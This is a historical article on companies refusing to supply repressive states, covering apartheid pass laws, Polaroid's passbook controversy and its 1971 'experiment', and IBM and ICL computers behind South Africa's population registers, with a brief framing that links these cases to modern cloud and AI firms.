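# Corporate refusal to supply repressive states, from apartheid-era computing to AI labs

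## Pass laws, population registers and the ways a firm can refuse a state

Corporate refusal to supply a repressive state means that a company ends, limits or attaches conditions to its business with a government because of how that government treats the people it rules. Some firms have done this unprompted, and others only after pressure from workers, shareholders, churches or their home governments. Many early cases arose from the campaign against apartheid in South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s, when the disputed goods were cameras, computers and software. In the 2020s, cloud and AI companies with armies and security agencies as customers faced the same question.

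Apartheid, from the Afrikaans for "apartness", was the system of racial rule that the National Party built after it won South Africa's 1948 election. The government assigned every person an official race, which determined where they could live, work, study and vote. Government leaders preferred the name "separate development" and defended the policy as a way for each ethnic group to govern itself in its own territory. In 1985 Black Africans made up 72 per cent of the population and whites 15.6 per cent, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *South Africa* (1988), a report by four lawyers who visited the country in 1987. Whites controlled Parliament throughout apartheid.

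### One man's papers

Themba, a fictional example, was born in 1932 in the Transkei, a rural, mainly Xhosa-speaking territory in the east, and found a factory job in Germiston, near Johannesburg. The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) set up a population register, a central record of every individual in the country. The Director of Census had to place each person in one of three classes, mainly using the 1951 census forms. A white person was someone who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as a white person". A "native" was a member, in fact or by general acceptance, of an "aboriginal race or tribe of Africa". "Coloured" covered everybody else. The Director classified Themba as a native, then assigned him an ethnic group, a tribe and an identity number. By the 1980s officials used four races, counting Indians separately.

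Definitions based on looks and reputation led to disputes. People could object to their own classification before a board of at least three people, then appeal to the Supreme Court. They could also object to someone else's if they paid a ten-pound deposit. Figures that the Minister of the Interior gave Parliament in March 1967, recorded in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1967), add up to 353 pending appeals, 242 of them in the Cape. *The Book of Life* (2014) traces how, over the same years, officials shifted the test from community acceptance to descent, which they determined from existing paperwork.

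The pass laws, which made Black people carry an identity document and limited where they could live, work and travel, were far older than apartheid. Slaves in the Cape had to carry passes from 1760. In 1952 the Natives (Abolition of Passes and Co-ordination of Documents) Act replaced the various existing documents with a single passbook. Its official name was the reference book, and officials afterwards insisted that passes no longer existed. The people who had to carry it called it the dompas, or "stupid pass". As Breckenridge recounts in *From Hubris to Chaos* (2002), the civil servant A. J. Turton had designed the book to absorb the loose permits, contracts and tax receipts then in use. A government committee had counted 28 different documents and forms.

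Themba would have received his in 1953, when mobile teams of clerks visited the large employers around Johannesburg under what they called the "factory system". He would have had to pay any overdue tax first. Most employers helped. The head of the Native Affairs Department reported that firms around Pretoria had raised no objection, and some paid for their workers' photographs. The Chamber of Mines feared protests and would not let the teams into the mine compounds until registration had begun in the Transkei.

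The passbook was to hold Themba's photograph, his place of origin, his employers, his tax payments, his medical examinations and his encounters with the police. It also carried the stamps that allowed him to be in Germiston. It had no space for the terms of his employment, so it recorded his obligations to the state but not his employer's obligations to him. A Durban official objected because his office was handling 200 to 300 breach-of-contract complaints a month from Black workers, but Pretoria overruled him on grounds of efficiency.

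The stamps mattered because no Black person could stay in a town for more than 72 hours without a legal ground. The International Commission of Jurists sets out the four grounds in the law's notorious Section 10:

- birth in that town and continuous residence there since
- ten years' continuous work for one employer there, or fifteen years' lawful residence
- being the wife or dependent child of a man who qualified in one of those ways
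- special permission, which usually meant a labour contract

Themba had only the contract. State labour bureaux issued such permission for up to a year at a time, and from 1968 migrant workers had to return to their place of origin once a year. Officials treated each trip home as a break in employment, so ten years in the same factory never counted as ten continuous years. A court rejected this reading in 1981, in a case brought by a contract worker named Rikhoto. Parliament responded in 1983 by adding a housing condition that few such workers could meet.

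A clause of the 1952 law, quoted in the 1970 press report *Where's Your Pass?*, let any authorised officer demand the passbook at any time. The identity cards of the 1950 Act were less of a burden, because if a policeman asked for one, the holder had seven days to take it to a police station. A chief clerk praised the passbook because police could ask for it and look through it instead of questioning a man.

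Copies of what the book recorded went to the Bewysburo, the bureau in Pretoria that kept the register and fingerprints of Black South Africans. The district office sent it Themba's registration card, and reports of his tax payments and movements followed. Police, tax collectors and town officials could ask the bureau to trace him. In mid-1954 it was receiving some 80,000 cards a month, more than its clerks could process.

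Themba faced arrest if an officer stopped him and he had no passbook, or one with the wrong stamp. A valid book did not always protect its owner. In an interview on Overcoming Apartheid's *Pass Laws* page, a Cape Town man, V. Qunta, recalled that his pass was in order, but an officer crumpled it, threw it at him and dragged him to the van. In another interview there, Jenny de Tolly said the average pass case took three minutes in court, and compared the court to a sausage machine. The penalty was a fine or prison. Officials could also "endorse out" a person, ordering him to leave town without a trial. People still came back. The lawyers of the 1987 mission calculated that a man from the Ciskei, another poor Xhosa territory, earned three times as much by working three months in Cape Town and spending nine in jail as by working a full year at home.

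Savage (1984), in *Pass Laws and the Disorganization and Reorganization of the African Population*, added up more than 17.25 million pass-law prosecutions between 1916 and 1982, with a peak of 693,661 in 1967/8. He warned readers to treat South African statistics as rough orders of magnitude. Minutes of a 1974 meeting had recorded senior officials agreeing to "colour" the figures, and there was no full count of people who left town without a trial. The totals also count prosecutions, so someone tried three times is counted three times. Supporters of the government argued that without pass laws, foreign Black workers would swamp South Africa in search of higher living standards.

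Themba's last change of status was automatic. The government had set aside about 13 per cent of the country as ten "homelands", one for each Black "nation" it recognised, with the Xhosa divided between two. A 1970 law made every Black South African a citizen of one of them, including people who had never lived there. When the Transkei became nominally independent in 1976, Themba lost his South African citizenship and became a foreigner in the town where he had worked for 23 years. Some eight and a quarter million people lost theirs as four homelands became nominally independent. Other states did not recognise these new countries, though Israel and Taiwan had dealings with Bophuthatswana. The government could now present racial discrimination as ordinary immigration control. In 1981 the authorities deported 3,666 people from Cape Town as Transkeians, with no recourse to a court.

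Parliament repealed the pass laws in 1986. The Population Registration Act lasted until 1991, according to the list of apartheid laws in the final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the period's abuses.

### Why the state bought abroad

The pass laws and population registers depended on clerks. Evans (1997) argues in *Bureaucracy and Race* that administration mattered as much as violence in keeping apartheid going, because it made coercion routine and drew surprising compliance from the Black majority. If Evans is right, a company that sold the state a camera or a tabulating machine was supplying the system's everyday tools.

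South Africa could not make most of those tools itself. Edwards and Hecht (2010), in *History and the Technopolitics of Identity*, found that the country had "virtually no indigenous computer industry" although its market for information technology grew by 20 to 30 per cent a year from 1960 to 1980. It imported all its computers, nearly all from a few American and European companies. The government, including its police and army, was the largest user. The machines were bulky, and a magazine survey in 1975 located 1,119 of them and guessed that the true total was about 1,500. Campaigners therefore saw that a few companies could cut off the supply and that outsiders could roughly count the machines. Whether computers made the registers work well is disputed. Polaroid's instant cameras, which produced photographs for passbooks, also drew protests because the state depended on a foreign product.

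### Four ways to refuse

A firm in this position has more choices than selling or leaving. Suppose that a European company makes printers for identity cards.

- Withdrawal is ending the firm's business in the country. The company closes its Johannesburg office and ships no more printers, parts or ink to South Africa.
- A customer ban is a refusal to sell to named customers while still selling to others in the country. The company goes on supplying banks and universities but turns down every order from the police.
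- A use ban is a sale with a restriction on what the buyer may do with the product. The company sells the Interior Department a printer for driving licences and forbids it to print passbooks.
- Staying on conditions is continuing to do business under a public code of conduct. The company keeps its factory open and publishes a yearly account of whether it pays Black and white workers equally for equal work.

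The ways a firm can refuse a state depend on different kinds of knowledge. Outsiders can check whether a firm has closed its office. A customer ban fails if the seller does not know the end user, who may not be the buyer. To enforce a use ban, the seller has to know what the customer does with the product after delivery, perhaps for years. Staying on conditions is easier to audit because the firm reports on its own conduct, but the firm may keep supplying the state with printers as before.

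Withdrawal is easy to confuse with divestment, partly because many writers call withdrawal "disinvestment". In divestment, an investor such as a pension fund or university sells its shares in companies that do business in the country. Another investor buys the shares, and the companies' shipments continue unless their managers respond to the pressure. A church that keeps its shares and votes for a resolution telling a company to leave is seeking withdrawal without divesting.

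### The state as a customer

Software, cloud and AI companies now list banned uses in advance in an acceptable-use policy, which is part of their terms. These policies typically prohibit fraud, spam and breaking the law. Customers accept the policy when they sign up, and a provider that discovers a breach can warn them, suspend the service or close the account. With most customers the hard part is detecting a breach, but states pose other difficulties.

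A ban on illegal use would not have stopped the passbook system, because a repressive state makes its own laws. Every step in Themba's story was authorized by statute or soon became so. South African judges could not strike down an Act of Parliament except over the status of the two official languages. The government lost the Rikhoto case in 1981 and later changed the law.

A state can also compel firms to take part in repression. In apartheid South Africa, no employer could lawfully hire a Black worker without clearance from a labour bureau, so a foreign firm hiring Black workers in Johannesburg had to apply the pass laws itself, even if it opposed them. A firm that stayed in the country on conditions still had to follow this rule or break the law.

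A state can also hide the end user. Edwards and Hecht describe how the South African government used front companies and secret agreements with private suppliers to get around export controls. As foreign pressure grew, even the number of large computers in ordinary administration became a secret. Many of the goods had both civilian and police or military uses, so a disguised order could look the same as an honest one. A firm that relied on official assurances had to trust the officials who gave them. In 1976 the Minister of Information, Connie Mulder, promised that laws and regulations guaranteed the proper use of personal data. By 1979 he had lost all his offices in a scandal over the misuse of public money.

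A firm that refuses to supply a state because it is repressive has to be able to explain the basis for that judgement. A population register alone is not enough evidence, since Sweden gave its residents personal identity numbers from 1947, though without digits for race. Firms can draw on several public standards, each with limits. United Nations resolutions carry the authority of governments, and in 1977 the Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa. But resolutions also reflect those governments' interests, and the United States, Britain and France had vetoed harsher sanctions that same year. Human rights law, starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, provides a fixed standard for particular practices, and lawyers used it in 1987 to examine South Africa's courts, schools and police. Democracy indices such as Freedom House's yearly ratings allow comparison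 between countries, but they rate a country as a whole, while a firm usually sells to one agency within it.

A government's judgement of a policy can also change. In the early 1960s the United States covertly encouraged South Africa's homelands policy because the policy made segregation look like a matter of borders, but by 1970 the United States condemned it outright.

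## Polaroid and the workers who opposed its passbook sales, 1970–1977

Polaroid, an American maker of instant cameras and film, faced one of the earliest campaigns by a company's own workers to end its business in South Africa. Between 1970 and 1977 it first barred certain customers, then stayed in the country on conditions, and finally withdrew. Polaroid sold there only through a Johannesburg distributor, Frank and Hirsch, so it depended on that firm to keep its promises about who could buy its products.

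### The ID-2 and the card on the notice board

The dispute centred on the ID-2, an identification system that Polaroid put on sale in late 1966. Jelonnek (2019) explains in *Polaroid in Südafrika* that the operator took a portrait with one camera and photographed the person's written details with another. After 45 seconds the operator pressed the two pictures together into one card and sealed it in plastic. Polaroid advertised the card as the most tamper-proof yet devised, because the face and the details formed a single photograph. An office could process up to 200 people an hour. By 1968, 325 American colleges had the system, and several US states made driving licences with it.

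Those features would also have suited a pass office. Ramirez's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa* reports that the system gave the operator two photographs. A clerk could put one in a passbook and keep the other on file.

In September 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at Polaroid's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was meeting Ken Williams, a company photographer she later married, for lunch. On a notice board they saw a mock-up of an identity card with a colleague's face and the name of a South African mines department. Williams said he had not known that Polaroid was in South Africa. Hunter, remembering a school lesson about apartheid, said the country was a bad place for Black people.

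The card did not mention passbooks. The photography scholar Jovonna Jones, who interviewed Hunter in 2024, reports that Hunter still does not know what the card was for or how it got there. Hunter and Williams spent two weeks in libraries reading about the pass laws, and on 1 October Williams took their findings to an executive. Managers first said they did not know whether the company had a presence in South Africa, then that any business there was small. Polaroid had sold its products there since 1938.

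### Three demands and a boycott

Hunter and Williams began handing out leaflets on 5 October. Three days later their group, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970), held a rally outside the headquarters and made three demands of the company:

- to announce a policy of complete disengagement from South Africa
- to state its position on apartheid publicly, in both the United States and South Africa
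- to give the profits it had earned in South Africa to African liberation movements

More than 200 people came, most of them Polaroid employees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). Chris Nteta, a Black South African studying at Harvard Divinity School, told them that American workers had never before challenged their employer over its part in an African country's affairs. A company spokesman, quoted in *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (1970), said Polaroid would not respond until it received the demands officially.

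The movement argued that Polaroid was using its Black employees as "tools to enslave our brothers". It also linked apartheid to conditions at home, citing company studies that found Polaroid paid Black workers 22 per cent less than white colleagues in the same jobs. On 27 October it called for a worldwide boycott of Polaroid products until the company stopped all sales to South Africa. The African National Congress, the main South African liberation movement, sent a telegram endorsing the demands.

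Polaroid's managers called the movement the work of "two or possibly three" disgruntled employees, according to Nteta's *The Polaroid Saga*. Edwin Land, the company's founder, feared that giving in would lead to more demands. In December Polaroid gave $20,000 to Boston's Black United Front, which already supported the boycott. At a public meeting, members of the Front voted to send half of it to the African National Congress and half to a Black group in Cairo, Illinois. Some of Polaroid's money therefore went where the workers had asked in their third demand, against the company's wishes.

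Williams left Polaroid soon after the rally. He said managers had told him on 9 October to keep quiet or risk his job. Jones writes that Polaroid then let him go but called his departure a resignation, while the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* states that the company fired him.

Hunter's dismissal is better documented. On 3 February 1971 she and Williams testified against Polaroid before the United Nations Special Committee on the Policies of Apartheid. Six days later the company warned all staff that anyone who publicly supported a boycott could lose their job. It suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, a colleague from the sales department, without pay on 10 February and fired both on 24 February, according to *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971). Polaroid told Hunter in a letter that she could not accept its wages while trying to damage its business,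 and did not mention South Africa. Polaroid had no union, so she could appeal only to company officers.

### How many passbook photographs?

Polaroid had issued its first denial on 6 October 1970, before the rally, in a staff memo from its assistant secretary, G. R. Dicker. Dicker wrote that the company had never sold the ID-2 to the South African government for use in the apartheid programme. It had refused orders from the Bantu Administration, which ran the pass system, and told its distributor, Frank and Hirsch, to do the same. Since 1967, Frank and Hirsch had bought about 65 of the systems and resold them to industrial firms and to the army and air force, which used them to identify their own personnel. Dicker wrote that Polaroid had traced every sale.

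Dicker also admitted in the memo that the Bantu Administration used standard Polaroid film for its photographs, though in other companies' cameras. He wrote that the film could be bought "anywhere in the world" and denied that Polaroid supplied it. On 21 October, however, the company told staff that it was "now discontinuing" the sale of any product, including film, that might serve the passbook programme.

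Contreas (1971), in *Actions at Polaroid*, called the two memos a direct contradiction. That is only partly fair, because Dicker's firmest denials concerned machines, and the later promise to discontinue sales mainly added film. But that promise implies that Polaroid had been supplying the film, at least indirectly.

Estimates of Polaroid's share of passbook photographs differ. In a March 1971 pamphlet, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement reported that the company had admitted the previous autumn that about 20 per cent of them were taken with Polaroid equipment. In April 1971 ten Polaroid employees defended the company in the magazine *Physics Today* and put the figure at 10 per cent, citing the company's own inquiries in South Africa. They said this figure referred to pictures on Polaroid film, taken with amateur cameras or with identification cameras from other American firms. They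 counted 52 ID-2 systems sold to private companies and 13 to the military, and said that no one had ever taken a passbook photograph with one.

The campaigners claimed much more. Rubenzahl wrote that the ID-2 was producing passbooks for all 15 million Black South Africans. Hunter wrote to *Physics Today* in September 1971 that all passbooks used instant film, though she named neither the ID-2 nor Polaroid in that sentence. The movement claimed in one leaflet that Polaroid's new camera "Imprisons a Black South African Every 60 Seconds".

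Jelonnek looked for a passbook that matched the ID-2's format or its lamination and found none. The ID-2 also went on sale thirteen years after clerks began issuing passbooks in 1953, so it could have been used only for replacements and newer books. The small number of machines is weaker evidence than the company implied, however, because the military's thirteen systems, at 200 people an hour, could have photographed 15 million people in about three years of eight-hour working days. There is no evidence that the army used them that way, and Jelonnek leaves open whether officials or mining companies ran trials. The evidence supports the narrower charge that Polaroid film went into a substantial minority of passbooks and that the company sold identification systems to the apartheid state's armed forces.

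### The "boost" button

In 2013 the London-based artists Broomberg & Chanarin showed photographs in Johannesburg that they had taken with an old Polaroid ID-2, which had a button that strengthened the flash. Broomberg said that black skin absorbs 42 per cent more light and that the button raised the flash by exactly 42 per cent, so he believed Polaroid had designed the button for passbook portraits.

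Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013), a post by someone who wrote a book on the company, rejects this. Polaroid built the ID-2 mainly for Americans, and set the normal exposure for white skin because most of its customers were white. The button helped with any darker-skinned sitter, including American students and drivers. Black skin also comes in many tones, so no single percentage fits them all. The writer accepts that executives probably treated whiteness as the norm.

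The rebuttal is more convincing, since Broomberg inferred the button's purpose from a matching number and offered no design records. The ID-2's wide use in American colleges is a simpler explanation for the button. But even if Polaroid added it for American customers, it would have worked just as well in a pass office.

### The 1971 experiment

On 25 November 1970 Polaroid published a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that it abhorred apartheid. It answered "We don't know" to the question of whether it would stop doing business in South Africa, and it worried that leaving might put Black people out of work. It had also formed a committee of fourteen Black and white employees to study the question, according to the text in Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* The committee sent two Black and two white employees to South Africa for ten days, none of them from the workers' movement.

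Chuck Jones, one of the Black members, spoke to the Johannesburg newspaper *Post* before flying home in December. He said people had told him that their passes, with photographs taken on a Polaroid, stood for injustice, and that the group could therefore recommend an immediate end to supplies. But he had also met a man in Soweto who favoured the "pass camera" because it limited the humiliation to a few minutes. The man argued that if Polaroid stopped selling, the government would let another dealer provide a slower camera. This was an early form of the substitution argument, which companies and governments used for years against leaving South Africa.

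In mid-January 1971 Polaroid announced that the group had unanimously recommended staying. Its new advertisement, "An Experiment in South Africa", ran in major American newspapers and twenty Black weeklies. The programme had four parts:

- Frank and Hirsch would end all sales to the South African government.
- The distributor and its suppliers would "improve dramatically" the pay and benefits of their non-white employees.
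- They would also train those employees for important jobs, as a condition of keeping Polaroid's business.
- Polaroid would spend part of its South African profits on Black education, including the costs of about 500 students and an office for a Black-run education association.

Before October 1970 Polaroid had refused to supply the ID-2 for passbooks but had allowed sales to the army. The ban now covered the whole state, including the military and police. Polaroid promised to review the results after a year, and argued that it could continue in South Africa "only by opposing the apartheid system". Because its sales there were less than 0.5 per cent of its worldwide business, it hoped to have more influence by persuading other American companies to join in.

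On 22 January the *Financial Mail*, a South African business weekly, examined Polaroid's distributor, Frank and Hirsch, which employed 155 Africans. The lowest-paid, 37 unskilled workers, earned R10 to R15 a month more than the legal minimum for their trade but R3 less than Johannesburg's 1969 estimate of what a Soweto family needed to subsist. (One rand was worth $1.40.) Polaroid's visitors had told the firm to pay R120 a month instead of R60. By late January the reported changes were one or two new African supervisors, with rises of R10 to R20. Most supervisors now earned between R150 and R200 a month, about as much as the firm's junior white typists.

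Black supervisors could not rise much further. They had no authority over white staff, and the Minister of Labour, Marais Viljoen, said in 1970 that he would act "within hours" if an employer put a white worker under a Black one. The firm that made Polaroid sunglasses in South Africa had fourteen African workers and two whites, and its owner held the top job.

Polaroid had more room to act on education. The association was to receive about R10,000, and the *Financial Mail* estimated that paying for 500 students would cost R58,000 a year. Together these would have taken between a third and a half of Polaroid's annual earnings in South Africa, which the paper estimated at R150,000 to R200,000. Campaigners pointed out that the advertising had cost about as much as a year of the programme.

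Margaret Marshall, a former president of the National Union of South African Students, made a more serious objection in a letter to an American newspaper. Polaroid had said that Black South Africans advised it to stay. But under South African law, anyone who advocated economic sanctions risked at least five years in prison, or even execution, so Marshall argued that nobody there could safely have told Polaroid to withdraw. South Africa's ambassador in Washington complained of a "holier than thou" approach, while its economics minister had no objection.

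Polaroid later told its shareholders that pay and conditions at Frank and Hirsch had improved. In *Polaroid’s Experiment in South Africa*, Mait looked back after fifty years and called the project's results mixed. The published figures show how little the project began with, but they come from its first weeks and don't measure what it achieved. The experiment was meant to last a year, but Polaroid kept selling through Frank and Hirsch for almost seven years.

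### How the ban failed

In November 1977 Robert Lenzner, a reporter at the *Boston Globe*, revealed that the distributor Frank and Hirsch had been breaking the ban by selling Polaroid film to the South African government for use in passbooks. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about the sales. On 21 November the company cut off its business in the country. The record of a 1978 television programme, GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*, calls Polaroid the first major American firm to withdraw for political reasons.

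In 1971 a U.S. House subcommittee held hearings on American business in southern Africa. Thomas Wyman, a senior vice-president of Polaroid, conceded in his testimony that ending direct sales would not necessarily stop the South African government from using any ID-2 systems already in the country, because it could obtain film for them indirectly. Williams testified after him and warned that Polaroid planned to use the ID-2 to control the American population. Jelonnek thinks this warning probably hurt the movement's credibility.

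The ban was hardest to enforce on film. A maker can trace the single sale of a camera, but a pass office needs new film for as long as it takes pictures. Boxes of film look alike, and a shop can sell them to a family or an official, so Polaroid could not have followed every box.

Polaroid could have followed its distributor's sales much more closely. Frank and Hirsch was the sole importer, and Polaroid compared its entire South African business to its trade with one large American department store. It could have made access to the distributor's invoices a condition of supply, as it had with pay and training. An auditor could then have looked for state customers and compared film imports with resales. Polaroid's staff could also have visited the government offices that photographed applicants and checked which film the clerks used. The company had already shown that such checks were possible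 when it traced the 65 ID-2 systems and estimated how many passbook pictures were on its film.

Polaroid apparently trusted the distributor instead. In a 1970 memo, Dicker had vouched for Frank and Hirsch on the grounds that its principals belonged to the opposition Progressive Party and that it practised "full equal employment" for Black workers. Within weeks, one of the distributor's directors told a Johannesburg newspaper that no such policy existed or could exist under South African law. That should have warned Polaroid not to rely on assurances about the company. If managers really did not know about the film sales in 1977, either nobody had checked the invoices or nobody had told them what the invoices showed.

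A good audit might have caught direct sales to the state, like those exposed in 1977, but it would have missed film that officials bought from a shop. Ending the relationship with Frank and Hirsch did not prevent such purchases either, since, according to Dicker, anyone could buy the film abroad.

### Influence on later campaigns and on the pass system

The historian Eric Morgan argues in *The World Is Watching* (2006) that the Polaroid experiment led other American firms to question their presence in South Africa and inspired student divestment campaigns at Harvard and elsewhere. It also influenced Leon Sullivan, who in 1977 published the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American employers in South Africa. Morgan concludes that the failure of engagement helped start a larger movement for complete withdrawal.

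There is good evidence that other companies were watching Polaroid. Land said in 1971 that they were telling it, "If Polaroid can't make the grade, none of us can." The experiment's conditions on pay and training also came six years before Sullivan's. But pressure on companies also came from elsewhere. By March 1971 the Episcopal Church had already demanded that General Motors leave South Africa, other churches had protested against Gulf Oil's support for Portuguese rule in Angola, and workers at IBM had spoken out about its South African sales. Democracy Now!'s *Polaroid & Apartheid* (2013) describes the Polaroid campaign as growing to target General Motors and Barclays Bank, though the church's challenge to General Motors was already under way. Morgan's case is stronger on Polaroid as a model for other employers than on the origins of the movement as a whole.

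The campaign was unusual because it began with employees who objected to their own company's product. Workers at the British computer maker ICL went on strike in 1978, and staff at Microsoft, Google and Amazon later campaigned over sales to the Israeli military.

There is no evidence that Polaroid's withdrawal weakened the pass system. By the company's figures, at least 80 per cent of passbook photographs in 1970 did not depend on its products, and other firms already supplied the Bantu Administration with cameras. Sixteen days before Polaroid left, The Press reported in *Vorster agrees to abolish passbooks* (1977) that Prime Minister John Vorster had agreed with homeland leaders to abolish the document. Their joint statement said the changes would remove "irritations, problems, and delays". The pass laws remained in force until 1986.

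## IBM, ICL and the computers behind the population registers

While Polaroid's workers were campaigning over film, two companies were selling South Africa computers for the records behind its identity documents. The British firm ICL computerised the Bewysburo's register of Black South Africans. IBM, an American firm with nearly half of the South African computer market, built the Book of Life register for everyone else. Campaigners believed that such systems let the police find any Black person within moments. Historians later found that the registers were slow, full of errors and of little help to the police, though the state benefited from them in other ways.

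### The bureau before computers

Fingerprints were the Bewysburo's weak point from the start. Anyone could throw away an unwanted passbook and apply for another under a new name, so the system's designer, A. J. Turton, wanted every holder's prints on file in Pretoria. Clerks could then compare a new applicant's prints with those on file and catch people who had already received a passbook. But before anyone could search the files, a trained person had to classify every set of prints by its patterns.

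*Biometric State* (Breckenridge, 2014) traces the problem through the department's files. In June 1952 an official called L. J. Lemmer calculated that one person could reliably handle no more than 30 sets of prints a day, and that the bureau would need 66 experts just to keep up with the young people turning sixteen. His superiors seem to have ignored him. By March 1955 the bureau had collected more than 1.2 million sets of prints and classified only 300,000. The work was badly paid, and only 12 of the 96 trainees hired in 1954 stayed. In mid-1955 the bureau's 130 officials could classify about 300,000 sets a year, and its director expected to need ten years to catch up on the men already registered.

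Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge and prime minister from 1958, wrote in April 1955 that the fingerprint project seemed "totally worthless", but he ordered his officials to go on issuing passbooks.

Without a working fingerprint index, the bureau could not reliably detect duplicates, and its director admitted in October 1955 that some people had received as many as nine passbooks. Forgery was another problem. The South African Bureau of Standards had boiled, heated and steamed samples of the laminated identity card in each book and concluded that nobody could alter it. Then police arrested a man who had been putting new names and photographs into old cards, and one of the bureau's fingerprint staff took a card apart with steam.

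The police had expected the Bewysburo to trace suspects for them. In 1959 a captain in the police's Criminal Bureau reported that the Bewysburo had received too many queries to process. Headquarters repeatedly told officers to stop sending requests there.

None of this protected Black South Africans from arrest, because a policeman in the street needed only to look at the passbook. In mid-1962 the police were making about 49,000 arrests a month under the passbook system. The books also helped the state collect tax, and receipts from Black men rose by about half a million pounds a year. A farm worker whose book was stamped "Farm Labour Tenant" could not leave without the farmer's written consent.

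### ICL and the register of Black South Africans

By the end of the 1950s officials hoped that machines would clear the backlog. Edwards and Hecht reconstructed the computerisation from the department's annual reports. In 1966 the bureau began converting its tax records, records of people's movements and the population register to magnetic tape. At first it sent punch cards to a data service run by International Computers and Tabulators, the company that became ICL. In 1967 it acquired its own ICL computer. IBM had wanted the contract but did not win it. The conversion took more than five years.

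The computer held text, including a name index to the fingerprint files. The prints stayed on paper in two sets of files, one arranged by fingerprint pattern and sex and the other by identity number. By 1966 the bureau had almost 10 million sets of prints, which it proudly called the second largest collection in the world. A computer could help a clerk find a known person's prints, but if the police had only a stranger's prints, someone still had to search the paper files and compare them by eye. Around 1979 the bureau and a state research council began to study automatic matching, but the project apparently never got beyond research.

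ICL sold the state many more machines. *Computerising Apartheid* (1978), a pamphlet by the Anti-Apartheid Movement, the main British campaign group, drew on confidential company documents and counted 588 ICL systems in South Africa and Namibia at the end of 1977, out of an estimated 1,436. The pass bureau had added two newer machines to its first, in 1972 and 1974. Regional pass authorities in Natal, the Orange Free State and the Transvaal had ICL computers, as did three homeland governments. The Transkei's arrived in October 1976, the month it became nominally independent, although the United Nations had called on governments not to deal with it.

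John Starkey, the head of ICL's South African company, defended the pass authorities' computers in March 1978. He said they handled rates and rents and that Black people were "treated fairly as a result". He said another computer stored the skills of Black workers, so that when an employer needed a skilled man "he can be easily traced". The Black Sash, a women's organisation that opposed apartheid, replied that the machines helped the authorities and made matters worse for Black people. Starkey's second example supports the critics, because Turton had designed the pass system to let officials trace workers and match them to vacancies.

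The police had used an ICL computer at their Pretoria headquarters since October 1973, and in 1978 ICL was replacing it with two larger ones. In a confidential memorandum that August, ICL's marketing director, Peter Ellis, wrote that the main uses would be salaries, personnel records and stores. Officers would also use terminals, some at border posts, to look for stolen goods and vehicles. The Anti-Apartheid Movement thought it inconceivable that the police would build such a network for stolen cars without opening it to the security police, who hunted the government's opponents.

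Each side's account was incomplete. Edwards and Hecht cite a semi-official police history that does describe the recovery of stolen vehicles as the computers' great early success. But it also records that in 1975 the police began a database of everyone they wanted, along with a name index to their fingerprints, neither of which Ellis mentioned. Police and pass officials also kept some political information on computer.

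### IBM and the Book of Life

Around 1970 the Department of the Interior relaunched its register of white, Coloured and Indian South Africans and hired IBM to build the database. Each person was to have one number and one fifty-page identity book in place of separate birth and marriage certificates, driving licences and gun licences. The department also wanted a continuously updated record of where everybody lived. It spent R10 million on Civitas, a thirty-storey tower in Pretoria with a room for the IBM computers in the basement and more than 500 clerks and data processors in the offices.

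Jack Clarke, a former managing director of IBM South Africa, recalled in 2004 that the idea for the population register had come from Sweden. South Africa collected all its records in one building, whereas the Swedish government had deliberately left its registers with some 300 municipalities, partly because the Nazis had used population records to organise genocide.

The project went wrong almost at once. The department began taking applications in February 1972, and within weeks it had so many that it restricted them to voters in certain districts and sixteen-year-olds without other papers. Six years later, nearly half of the 7.5 million people the project was meant for still had no book. The government had also planned to take over driving licences from local authorities, but had to postpone the deadline year after year. The new licences were easily forged slips of paper stuck into the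 book. In *The Book of Life*, Breckenridge calls the IBM-era project "a simple failure", but finds that the cheaper register of the 1950s had been surprisingly successful at assigning identities and races to six million people from the 1951 census returns.

The population register kept racial classification going. From 1967, when descent became the test of race, officials could look up how the state had classified a person's parents. They added about 100,000 people a year, mostly from hospital birth records, and assigned each a race. The minister told Parliament that people learned their classification only when they applied for an identity card after turning sixteen. According to WISER, a research institute in Johannesburg, the Book of Life made the government's four racial categories last, even though the book was an administrative disaster.

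Conrad (1982) reported in *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains*, published in the magazine *Multinational Monitor*, that the Interior Department ran this register on two IBM 370 mainframes holding details of seven million people. IBM officials said the installation was not objectionable because it did not cover the Black population, whose passbook records were on another company's computer. Conrad replied that IBM's equipment played a key part in the racial classification on which apartheid rested.

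Conrad has the stronger argument in this exchange. IBM's statement was accurate, but to keep a register of people who were not Black, officials first had to decide who was. The classification also harmed people whose records IBM's machines held, since the government used it to decide where Coloured and Indian families could live. IBM had bid to computerise the Black register as well, and it stayed out of the pass system because it lost to ICL, not because it refused the work.

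IBM could have made the stronger argument that refusing would not have undone the racial categories, because officials had already classified millions of people with paper forms and punched cards before the company won the contract. A refusal might only have made the register slower to use and harder to keep up to date.

### "Automating Apartheid"

Conrad worked for NARMIC, a research programme of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. The article previewed NARMIC's *Automating apartheid* (1982), a 107-page booklet on American computer exports and the arms embargo. The booklet became one of the best-known accounts of how the South African state used computers.

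NARMIC's researchers had little information to work from. The government had tightened press censorship, and the once thick annual reports of the police and the pass department had shrunk to a few pages. Campaigners searched trade magazines, newspapers and advertisements instead. They could often show that an agency had bought a computer, but rarely what it used the machine for.

The booklet's chapter on the pass system opens with an imagined police raid. An operator asks a computer for the names and addresses of all Black people on Victoria Street, with their pass numbers and fingerprints. The details appear on a screen and go to the police at the same time. According to the researchers, imported computers made such an operation "simple".

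Edwards and Hecht found that the routine street searches campaigners had in mind were probably impossible. The fingerprints were on paper in Pretoria, so nobody could have called them up on a screen in 1981. The rest of the search depended on up-to-date addresses. Even in 1955 the bureau had been nine months behind in recording people's movements, and the people the police most wanted to find had good reason not to report theirs. By 1978 the police had only 55 terminals nationwide, too few for routine searches.

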